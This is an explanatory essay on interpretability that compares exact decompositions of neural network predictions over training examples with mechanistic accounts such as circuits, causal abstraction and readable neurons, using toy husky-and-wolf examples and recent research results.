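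Maps based on plain gradients changed, as they should. Maps from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation stayed the same even as more of the network became random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in an image without a trained model.

The results for integrated gradients are especially relevant because that method's scores add up to the network's output. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in one of the method's maps after randomising several blocks of the network. But the signs of the scores had changed so much that their rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost immediately. The scores were sensitive to the weights, but a person looking at the map could easily have missed the change.

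*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the weight test's results depend on the data. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Researchers still use the original approach to check that a new kind of map responds to the weights, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

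Contributions from training examples depend on the labels. Swapping two labels in the toy training set changed wolf B's contribution from +0.4 to −0.4. The similarities wouldn't have changed, because in a linear model the gradient kernel depends only on the two photos being compared. So a gallery of the training photos most similar to the husky would look the same for a classifier with shuffled labels or random weights. In a deep network the kernel also depends on the weights, but in the very wide networks that Jacot and colleagues studied, it barely changes during training, so the gallery would be almost the same before and after training.

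Passing a randomisation test shows only that an explanation depends on the network in some way. Predicting the result of an intervention is a harder test. Šekrst and Geld use an experiment on the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 as their benchmark. Anthropic researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and identified an internal feature for Texas that seemed to lead to the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what the Texas feature did, the replacement would probably not have produced that answer. One weakness is that the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the original, though the new answer came from the original model.

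### What the exact sum puts at risk

If the total of an exact sum doesn't match the network's output, the code probably has a bug or the calculation used too few points along each step. A matching total can't confirm any particular belief about the network, because the identity holds for every smooth network trained this way. No result of retraining or editing the network could disprove the identity.

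The claim that ten particular training examples drove the answer can be tested by removing them and training again. Yan and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they removed the ten most supportive cases, and a claim that those ten drove the decision would have failed it.

The choice of comparison can determine whether such a test is informative. Eftekharizadeh searched language models' activations for a direction that recorded which option the expert had supposedly chosen. In the most impressive case, editing the model along this direction had a clear effect, larger than that of a random direction with similar geometry. But Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the option labels. That direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had supposedly chosen.

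A similar control for training examples would be to remove ten examples that the same method selects for a different photo of the same class. If that damages the prediction just as much, the original ten may matter for the class, but they don't explain this prediction. Representer points would probably fail this test, since they rank the training examples almost identically for every input of a class. The influential sentences in Dai and colleagues' grammar experiments did well on a comparable test, because removing the sentences selected for one grammatical phenomenon did very little damage to another.

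Eftekharizadeh takes a failed test to show that a claim is "not established", which is weaker than showing that it is false. The same caution applies to claims about training data. The earlier model trained on two copies of the same point until its weight stopped changing. Removing one copy did not change the final output, even though both had contributed to training.

### A description that identifies but doesn't explain

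Natural language autoencoders, which Šekrst and Geld criticise, are a parallel case. Training rewards them for rebuilding a network's internal state accurately from an English description. For three Claude models, the rebuilt states captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning these words may be enough to identify the state. If so, replacing the part about bad news with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the score.

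Some evidence suggests that the score works this way. The developers removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the rebuilding became. True claims mattered more than false ones, but false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness rather than truth, and they add that invented details didn't become rarer during training. But the experiment tested only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

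A table of training examples reproduces the output exactly, but readers can attach equally untested explanations to it. Next to wolf B's contribution of +0.4, one person might write "because of the snow" and another "because of its face". The total is 0.4 either way. Only the snow explanation is right, because wolf B's face score is zero, but we know this from looking inside the toy model, not from the total. The comparison with a language model's explanations is slightly misleading, because the contributions themselves come from a fixed calculation on recorded data, whereas a language model can make up a phrase.

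### Explanatory virtues

In the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science for a broader set of standards. They want a way to choose between competing explanations because two research groups had explained the same network by mutually inconsistent mechanisms, and both explanations had seemed valid.

On one account, a valid mechanistic explanation must be about the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace causes step by step without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out to be false. Writing a prediction as a sum over training examples doesn't qualify, because those examples aren't inside the trained network.

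Among valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer those with more explanatory virtues. Some of these have mathematical definitions. The accuracy of an explanation E is the probability of the observed data x₁, …, xₙ if E is true. Fruitfulness is the same probability for data that wasn't available when someone came up with E. Co-explanation measures how much better E accounts for the observations together than one at a time:

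log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / Πᵢ P(xᵢ | E) ]

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most important virtues of an explanation are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase log(accuracy) minus complexity.

They test these standards on what they call the straightforward explanation, a full trace of the network's calculation on an input. The table includes their scores for the trace and an assessment of training-example explanations by the same standards.

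| Virtue | Full trace | Exact path-based sum | Representer points | "These ten examples drove the answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes, often for a refitted network | Only if retraining confirms it |
| Traces causes | From input to output | From training to output | No | Partly |
| Could turn out false | Yes | Only through errors in calculation | Only through errors in calculation | Yes |
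| Simple | No | No | No | Yes |
| Treats many inputs together | No | No | Partly, with fixed weights | No |
| Predicts new cases | No | No | Partly, given the features | Yes, what retraining would do |
| Hard to vary | No | Only given the training record | Only given the final loss slopes | Only if other examples do worse |
| Uses general laws | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The score for being hard to vary depends on what the explanation has to fit. If it only has to fit the output, we can move 0.1 from wolf B's contribution to wolf A's and still get 0.4. If it also has to fit the record of training, each entry has only one correct value.

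The exact sum does best on general laws, since it follows from the update rule and holds for any smooth network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that work on circuits, which are groups of internal parts that together produce a behaviour, lacks this virtue. But the sum does badly on simplicity and fruitfulness, which they rank much higher. The claim about ten examples is simple and yields a prediction about retraining, but it may be false.

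### Exactness as a safeguard

Defenders of exact sums can reply that the alternatives have a poor record. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several studies in which plausible explanations of a network turned out to be incomplete or to correspond to nothing inside it. Guided Backpropagation produced convincing maps for networks with random weights. Engel and colleagues' last-layer surrogate nearly matched its network on clean images but failed badly on images with a yellow square. Jacovi and Goldberg cite research finding that even experts put too much trust in explanations with no guarantee of faithfulness. A reader usually can't tell from an approximate score alone how much it misses, but can detect that part of an exact sum is missing because the total no longer matches the output.

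I think this is an advantage, but it protects only against omissions. Integrated gradients produce scores that add up correctly, but their maps could still mislead a viewer who looked at the outline of the bird and ignored the scores' signs. Exactness can also be easy to achieve, because adding a term for whatever is left over makes any sum exact. Bushnaq and colleagues add such a term to make their components match the weights, but they require that switching it off not change the output. In a sum over training examples, the starting output b has no such restriction, and after fine-tuning it may account for most of the prediction.

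Exactness is most useful when an explanation shows only some of the terms in the sum. In Yan and colleagues' bidding example, the six cases shown favoured a different bid from the full sum. A reader who sees both totals can tell that the six cases don't account for the decision. They couldn't check this with similarity scores that don't add up to the output.

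## Mechanism: how the network computes its answer

Researchers who look for mechanisms think an explanation should describe the steps a network carries out when it classifies a photo. An exact sum over training examples can reproduce every output without matching any of those steps. The researchers' idea of explanation comes largely from the life sciences, which explain an organ or a cell by finding its working parts.

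### Parts, activities and organisation

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) follows William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen in defining a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, what those parts do and how they are organised. A heart, for example, has chambers that contract and valves that open and close. If the valves were in the wrong places, the heart wouldn't move blood in one direction, so a list of its parts alone wouldn't explain how it pumps.

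Williams and colleagues stress that mechanisms exist at many levels. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple activity, or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. They also say a mechanistic explanation should support intervention, because people who know which parts produce an outcome know what to change.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply these ideas to neural networks. Their definition requires a mechanistic explanation to be about the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace causes without gaps and be falsifiable. The first condition excludes the software around the network, such as tools or prompting strategies. They contrast explanations that trace causes with nomological ones, which appeal to general laws. Deriving a prediction from Domingos's theorem is partly nomological, since it relies on a rule that holds for every smooth network. A path-based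 sum also traces causes, but from the training examples to the weights, and the mechanist wants the chain from the photo to the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't dismiss other kinds of explanation as useless.

### A circuit found and tested

Interpretability researchers usually describe a network's parts as features and circuits. A feature is a property that the network encodes internally, such as the presence of a curve in an image. A circuit is a group of connected features that, with the weights between them, carries out a particular task. If we draw the network as a graph with neurons as points and weights as arrows, a circuit is a small piece of that graph.

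In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) tested a circuit-finding method on a network so small that they knew which circuits the method should find. The network compresses five input numbers into two hidden values and then has to output the original five. This is possible because few of the inputs are active at the same time.

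The two hidden values define a point in a plane, and each input has its own direction in that plane. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the five directions are evenly spaced. If only the first input is active, with a value of 1, the point lies one unit along the first direction. Each output measures how far the point lies along its own direction, which gives 1 for the first output, 0.31 for the two outputs with neighbouring directions and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU units turn the negative values into zero, and a threshold can remove the small positive ones. The circuit for the first input therefore consists of the weights that place it in the plane and the weights that read it out.

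The method works from gradients, without access to this picture. It compares the network's output on one input with its output on another chosen at random, and computes how each parameter affects the difference. It then searches for a small set of directions in parameter space, a few of which can be combined to nearly reconstruct any of these gradients. When Chrisman and colleagues allowed five directions, the method found one circuit for each input. The reconstruction still had an error of 19%, which they link to interference when several inputs are active together.

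Chrisman and colleagues tested the circuits by moving the network's weights along one circuit's direction and measuring how the outputs changed on 1,000 inputs. With the first circuit, the change mainly affected cases where the first input was active, with small effects on inputs that interfere with it. By moving the weights far enough, they could switch off that computation completely. The test could have failed, because if the method had mixed two inputs into one circuit, the change would have disrupted both. Their results for real transformers and image networks are only preliminary, and they say that switching off a computation is harder in models with more complicated loss landscapes.

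### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a general framework for this kind of test. A researcher writes a simple account of what the network does, with named intermediate steps, and matches each step to a part of the network. The researcher then makes the same change to a step and to its matching part, often by giving each the value it would have had on a different input. The account is correct, at its own level of detail, if it and the network keep giving the same results after such changes.

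The earlier network with two ReLU units, f = ReLU(s + p) − ½ ReLU(−p), shows how such a test can expose a mistake. Here s is the snow score and p is the face score. The first unit outputs 1 for the husky on snow, (2, −1), and 0 for a husky without snow, (0, −1), so someone might suggest that it detects snow.

1. On the husky without snow, the network outputs −0.5, which means "husky".
2. We run it on that photo again, but give the first unit the value 1 from the husky on snow. The output rises to 0.5, or "wolf", as we would expect if the unit detected snow.
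3. We repeat this with the unit's value from a wolf without snow, (0, 1). Neither photo has any snow, so a snow detector would have the same value on both, and the output should stay at −0.5. It rises to 0.5.

The first unit can't be a snow detector. An account in which the unit adds the two scores and keeps the total if it is positive passes both tests. Williams and colleagues say causal abstraction formalizes the idea that descriptions of a network at different levels can serve different purposes.

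### The training photos are absent

The mechanist's most direct objection to the decompositions is that a network doesn't have access to its training data when it makes a prediction. If we delete the data after training, the network still gives the same answers. If an explanation of a prediction has to refer to things in the network, "it compared this photo with its training photos" is false, because no such comparison takes place.

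The toy husky classifier can be built in two ways. One program stores the four training photos, computes the new photo's similarity to each, and adds up the weighted results. The other stores only the two weights, 0.4 and 0.4. Both output 0.4 for the husky on snow. If we delete wolf B from the first program's memory, its output falls to 0. If we delete every copy of wolf B from the computer running the second program, its output is still 0.4. Wolf B is therefore part of the first mechanism but not the second, although the same formula describes both.

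The weights don't even determine which photos the comparison would involve. Training for one step on a single wolf photo with the numbers (4, 4) would also have produced the weights 0.4 and 0.4. The resulting classifier would carry out the same multiplications as the one trained on four photos, so it makes little sense to say that one compares its input with four photos and the other with one.

Guo and colleagues treat training as storing information about the examples in the weights, and prediction as retrieving that information by similarity. On this view, the network doesn't need copies of the training photos, just as a person can use what they learned from a book without having the book.

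This description is reasonable for the toy classifier, because adding up the training photos and then multiplying the sum by the new photo gives the same result as multiplying each training photo by the new one and then adding. In this sense, the weights are a kind of memory. In a deep network, however, the formula compares gradients at the parameter values the network had throughout training. The finished network no longer has those earlier values, and it doesn't compute gradients to make a prediction. "Retrieval" therefore describes how a deep network's output relates to its training, not what the network does when it runs.

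The memory view can still help explain learning. Guo and colleagues apply it to diffusion models, which receive a code for the current noise level at each step, with similar codes for similar levels. They infer that a model's prediction at one noise level depends mainly on what it learned from training examples at nearby levels. A description of the finished network's circuits wouldn't include this dependence.

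Some image generators suffer from mode collapse, in which they turn many different random inputs into nearly the same few images. The kernel helps explain how a preference for those images spreads, because changing the shared parameters for some inputs also affects others with similar gradients. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the formula alone doesn't explain why the preference arises.

I think the absent-data objection is correct about what happens when a network runs, and it rules out much of the language of comparing and looking up. But it doesn't refute the sum as an account of training. Explaining why the toy classifier gives snow a weight of 0.4 requires mentioning wolves A and B, which no study of the finished classifier could reveal.

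### One similarity for the whole network

Another objection is that the gradient kernel sums over every parameter in the network, so it doesn't show which parts made two photos similar or how those parts work.

The network with two ReLU units has six parameters, counting each unit's two input weights and one output weight. The table shows its gradient kernel between the husky on snow and each of two other photos: wolf A, (2, 1), and an invented husky with no snow and an extreme face score, (0, −4.8).

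| Photo compared with the husky on snow | From the first unit | From the second unit | Gradient kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Husky without snow | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The kernel rates both photos as equally similar to the husky on snow, but wolf A's similarity comes from the unit that pushes the answer towards "wolf", while the other photo's comes from the unit that pushes it towards "husky".

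The table also suggests the reply, which is to split the total up again. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for the exact path kernel. It keeps a separate score for every combination of training example, parameter and training step. These scores, together with the network's starting output and a term for weight decay, still add up to the network's output. We can add up different groups of scores to calculate how much a layer contributed, or how much one example contributed through that layer.

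Their formula also covers AdamW, a widely used version of the Adam optimiser, and it is exact for the actual training run. The formula for Adam from Guo and colleagues holds only on average and has an error. Eichin and colleagues checked theirs on two image classifiers and on a small transformer that does modular addition. The sum reproduced every classification with 100 points along each training step, but matched only 75% of the transformer's answers with 10 points.

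To test whether the parameter scores are meaningful, the researchers ranked an image classifier's parameters by importance and set the lowest-ranked 70% to 99% to zero, leaving the output layer intact. The pruned network was about as accurate as one produced by an established method that retrains the network as it prunes, and its outputs stayed closer to the original network's. Because the test intervenes on the trained network, it gives a mechanist some reason to take the scores seriously.

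The scores still measure what changed during training, which isn't always what the trained network depends on. A parameter that starts with a useful random value and never changes gets no score from the training examples, even if the network would fail without it. The full set of scores is also enormous. A network with 100,000 parameters and ten outputs, trained on 10,000 images for 1,000 steps, has ten trillion scores for each prediction. Eichin and colleagues reduce the computation by adding up gradients before multiplying them, but this loses the finer detail.

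### Features that training creates

The kernel also changes as the network learns, and mechanists can argue that this change is what needs explaining. In a network with a fixed kernel, such as the infinitely wide networks of Jacot and colleagues, the hidden neurons keep the functions they had before training. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if such a network needed a car detector, one would have to exist among its random starting neurons, which is extremely unlikely. The network would also gain very little from learning one task before another, yet transferring features between tasks works well in practice.

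One commenter on the post doubted this interpretation because fixed kernels had performed about as well as networks on several tasks, and because useful features might be combinations of neurons rather than single neurons. The post's author cited a study comparing ordinary networks with the fixed kernels computed from them. The kernels were 0.5% less accurate on handwritten digits, 13% less accurate on CIFAR and 18% less accurate on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of more varied photos. The gap narrowed in wider networks but didn't close. The commenter found this evidence moderately convincing. Guo and colleagues likewise report that the best networks substantially outperform such kernels, and conclude that the kernel must change a great deal during training.

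Domingos's theorem allows for this, because the path kernel includes gradients from throughout training. But the features the network has learned are then hidden inside the measure of similarity. In a small invented network, let f = a(u₁s + u₂p), with a = 1 and both u's at zero. The gradient kernel is then the ordinary inner product of two photos, which is 3 for the husky on snow and wolf A, and 2 for the husky on snow and husky D. Suppose training raises u₁ to 1, so that the network has a hidden feature for snow. The kernel rises to 7 for wolf A and remains 2 for husky D. The husky on snow has become more similar to wolf A because the network has learned to respond to snow. An explanation that starts from the similarity assumes this learned feature and does not explain it.

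Guo and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is a general problem. They found that, during training, the gradient kernel develops a structure that reflects the classes, and that its agreement with the labels tracks the progress of learning. If photos become similar partly because the network puts them in the same class, then explaining the label "wolf" by the photo's similarity to wolf photos comes close to repeating the answer.

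Domingos claims that deep learning discovers no new representations and only selects features from a predefined space. This is fair for a network with a fixed kernel, but for other networks the space has to include the gradients at every parameter value that training might reach. In the small network above, the gradient with respect to a is u₁s + u₂p, which could be any weighted combination of snow and face. Choosing the right combination is what most people mean by learning a feature, so a network can select from this space and still discover new representations in the usual sense.

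Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) describes a neuron in a language model that detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The architecture made such a neuron possible, but we learn little about the neuron from knowing that.

Defenders of the sums can answer that training examples also caused these changes, so the features can be decomposed too. Eichin and colleagues prove that their formula works for the activations inside a network as well as for its output. We could therefore write the "do it yourself" neuron's response to a sentence as an exact sum over training text. That sum would also have a kernel, built from the neuron's gradients, so we would face the same question one layer down. In the first layer, the new input's side of the kernel is simple, because the gradient of a weighted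 sum with respect to its weights is the input. But each training example's side still depends on what all the later layers had learned by that point in training.

### Tracing a part to the data that formed it

A circuit describes what a part of the network does, and a sum over training examples can explain why the network has that part. The two can complement each other, and some researchers have tried to connect them.

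An early attempt, *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, stays close to the exact sum for the weights. The researchers trained a language model with 12 million parameters and recorded how much each piece of training text changed each parameter, except those in the layers that translate between words and numbers. They then looked for parameters that changed unusually sharply and for words that were common in the text that caused those changes.

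Training text containing the word "war" had caused many of the sharp changes to one neuron in the last layer. The experimenters switched this neuron off and found that the prediction changed in 56% of the places where the model predicted "war" either with the neuron or without it. They couldn't have found this effect from the neuron's activations alone, because other neurons responded much more strongly to "war". The neuron also affected many other words. The method did badly in early layers, where switching off one neuron changed the predictions of 330 words, only 8 of which the experimenters had identified from the training text. Recording the changes to neurons during training took 882 gigabytes for this tiny model.

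In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied a better-understood part of language models, the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If "Ada" was followed by "Byron" earlier in a text and "Ada" appears again, the head makes "Byron" more likely. They adapted influence functions to estimate how each training sample affects one head. They replaced the loss on a test example with a measure of how well the head continues patterns, and used only that head's parameters in the calculation. The result is an approximation, not an exact decomposition.

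They then retrained small models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, through the period when the heads form. When they left out the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, the heads formed later or more weakly. When they repeated those samples, the heads formed sooner. Leaving out or repeating the same number of random samples had no such effect. The most influential samples were highly repetitive text, such as XML code, LaTeX documents, database entries and meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg".

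This is good evidence that the samples affect how quickly induction heads form. Chen and colleagues call the samples necessary for the heads, which seems too strong. The models eventually reached similar scores with or without the samples, and the heads still improved noticeably when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the data. The researchers themselves conclude that the heads develop from the training data as a whole.

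In-context learning, a model's ability to use information from earlier in its input, also improved when induction heads formed faster and declined when they formed more slowly. Chen and colleagues take this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but it is a little less direct than that because repetitive text could also train other parts of the model that help with the same ability. Switching off the heads in a trained model would distinguish between these possibilities.

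Researchers have applied the method to models with up to 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain them because of the cost. We therefore know which training samples the method selects for those models, but not whether removing the samples would change the models' predictions.

Eichin and colleagues use a single set of scores to study both sides of the question. They applied their decomposition to a transformer that first memorises the answers to modular addition problems and only much later learns to solve new ones. They found that, after memorising, the network builds internal steps for representing the problem, and its first and last layers then align with those steps. During a large language model's pretraining, the outer layers contributed most at first, and the middle attention layers gained influence later. These findings describe whole layers, so they are much less detailed than a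 circuit-level explanation.

### Readable neurons

Critics of the decompositions need an alternative that works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new data. They argue that the project would be intractable if this conjecture were false.

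For years, researchers struggled to interpret individual neurons. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons, and they trained additional models, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts. But Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a language model at a single layer usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

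Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues that the neurons were readable all along. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, and estimates that about 90% of these units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the other 2% to 4%. He presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

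In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of neurons in a different Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Its simulations of a neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. It could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These predictions could have failed, so they support the descriptions much better than a list of plausible examples would.

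In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, examine what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" both when a text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel, though the two inputs have little in common. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

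Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests whether this is useful. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. This is a warning for data attribution too, because researchers such as Matlin and colleagues have used unlearning as a substitute for retraining models without certain documents.

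### Coverage and cost

Even if each neuron is readable, explaining a prediction requires knowing how the active neurons work together, and there may be very many of them. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied while raising the model's loss by only 2.9%. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons, and they did not switch off any activations in a block that processes every token.

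inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The increase was much smaller in some other families, and only 1.4-fold in one of them. These counts don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. They do mean that an account of one prediction could have hundreds of thousands of parts even if every part had a clear label.

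It is also uncertain how far the findings extend. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories can check them on models with unpublished architectures, though at least some of the work probably carries over. It also notes that one reason to study mechanisms is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may be wrong in those situations.

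Some doubt remains even when an explanation is tested by intervention. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a similar false result from a 2009 study, in which researchers showed a dead salmon photos of people in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

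A mechanistic account of a large model can therefore be as long and as hard to check as a sum over thousands of training examples. But a particular mechanistic claim is easier to test, because researchers can switch off a neuron in the finished network and see the effect at once. Finding out how the network would have behaved without a particular training example generally requires training it again.

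## Whether there is one correct decomposition

Two exact sums can assign different values to the same training photo, as representer points and the least-squares method did for wolf A. Path-based sums are more constrained because they must match the record of training as well as the final output. But they also depend on choices that the network and its training record don't determine.

### Choices inside the exact sum

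The analyst has to choose which output to decompose into a sum. If a training photo raises a network's raw scores for all classes by the same amount, it contributes to the raw score for "wolf" but not to the log-probability of "wolf", because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores.

The sum also needs a route from each recorded set of parameters to the next. The exact path kernel follows a straight line, along which all the parameters change together. According to *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, a route that changes them one at a time is equally valid and reproduces the same outputs.

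The route can still affect the shares. Suppose the output on the query is u × v, and in one step training example A raises u from 1 to 2 while training example B raises v from 1 to 2. The output rises from 1 to 4. If u changes first, A contributes 1, because v is still 1, and B contributes 2. If v changes first, these contributions are swapped. On the straight line, u and v change together, so each example contributes 1.5 and no ordering of the parameters is needed. Real steps are usually much smaller, which reduces the difference between routes. If u and v each rose by 0.01, A's contribution would be between 0.0100 and 0.0101 on all three routes.

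For a given output and route, the training record determines each example's total contribution, but not how that total divides between weight and similarity. A change in one can offset a change in the other, as with the choice between raw scores and log-probabilities.

Even when two networks compute the same function, their similarities between inputs can differ. For example, the network f(x) = a × u × x computes 4x both with a = u = 2 and with a = 4 and u = 1. The gradient kernel between x = 1 and itself is a² + u², which is 8 in the first case and 17 in the second.

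Adam makes it harder to separate one example's share from another's, because it rescales each step by an amount that depends on all the examples together. In a simplified case, one example pushes a parameter up with a strength of 3, another pushes it down with a strength of 1, and the optimiser divides both by the size of the total, 2. The shares are then 1.5 and −0.5. Without the second example, the optimiser would divide by 3, and the first example's share would be 1. The usual sum assigns the full 1.5 to the first example, although 0.5 of that is there only because of the second.

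### The same function with different shares

A model with one parameter shows how far the shares can drift while the function stays the same. Let f(x) = wx, with training points (1, 1) and (2, 0). No value of w fits both. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the two points, and gradient flow starts from w = 0. The two points push w at the rates

dw/dt = ½(1 − w) − 2w

where the first term comes from (1, 1) and the second from (2, 0). The pushes balance at w = 0.2, where one is +0.4 and the other is −0.4. The solution is w = 0.2(1 − e^(−2.5t)), so by time 10 the model has practically stopped changing, and its prediction for x = 1 is 0.2.

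For this query the output is just w, so each point's contribution is its push added up over time:

- (1, 1) contributes 0.4t + 0.04(1 − e^(−2.5t)).
- (2, 0) contributes −0.4t + 0.16(1 − e^(−2.5t)).

At time 10 the contributions are 4.04 and −3.84, and at time 100 they are 40.04 and −39.84. Both pairs add up to 0.2, and the two models give practically identical predictions for every input, so we could not work out which pair belongs to which model by testing the finished functions. The decomposition describes the history of training, in which two opposing contributions cancelled each other for ten times as long in the second model.

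The learning-rate schedule matters for the same reason. As Guo and colleagues note, Domingos's formula can include a schedule as an extra factor inside the integral. Two schedules could therefore both leave w at 0.2 but produce very different contributions.

The contributions don't drift like this if the model fits every point exactly. Suppose the training points are (1, 0.2) and (2, 0.4) instead. The model again ends at w = 0.2, but both errors go to zero, so both pushes stop and the contributions settle at 0.04 and 0.16. Language models can't fit their training text exactly, because the same words can have several continuations. Their contributions could therefore drift if training went on long enough.

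Weight decay adds another choice, because its pull towards zero doesn't come from any example. With a penalty of 0.05w² on the original two points, w settles at about 0.19. If we treat the pull as a separate term, the contributions at time 100 are 40.42 from (1, 1), −38.31 from (2, 0) and −1.92 from weight decay, and all three keep growing in size. But the weight that the penalty shrinks was built up by the examples, so we could instead shrink each example's accumulated share at the same rate. The shares then settle at 4.04 and −3.85, which are exactly the representer contributions.

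Representer points don't solve the problem, even though they depend only on the finished model, the data and the penalty. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the model's prediction hardly changes, but the representer contributions become 40.04 and −39.84. Other exact methods give much smaller numbers:

| Decomposition of f(1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-based sum, time 10 | 4.04 | −3.84 | 0.20 |
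| Path-based sum, time 100 | 40.04 | −39.84 | 0.20 |
| Representer points, penalty 0.05w² | 4.04 | −3.85 | 0.19 |
| Least-squares case coefficients | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Shapley values | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |

### Many circuits in one network

Researchers who look for mechanisms have a similar problem, because more than one circuit in a network can account for its behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of those 85 circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR. The circuits had about 536 valid readings each on average, or roughly 45,500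 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. They checked each match with the kind of intervention used in causal abstraction. Two different algorithms for XOR both matched the network perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to assign their steps to neurons.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

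The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings. The first two differ only in the gate for the output neuron, which receives values P and Q from two other neurons. The gate is "not P" in one reading and "Q and not P" in the other. These gates give different outputs only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens for any input to the network. Not all the disagreement is this harmless, though, because the two XOR algorithms involve different intermediate steps.

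Language models also have competing circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". They searched for circuits with a penalty for reusing connections from one they had already found. Two of the resulting circuits ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. Each had more than 1,100 connections, but they shared only 96. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

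Those 11 were enough to get more than 90% of the sentences right, so there seems to be a common core. The researchers then reduced this core to three connections, which got 87% right. Removing any one of the three from the full model hardly affected its accuracy, but removing any two lowered it from 100% to about 31%. Even this core isn't always necessary. When the researchers separated the sentences by name order, they found accurate circuits for each order that used none of the three.

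Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reach the more reassuring conclusion that different circuits can share a mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models, all for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked different, but connections found with common tokens also helped with rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

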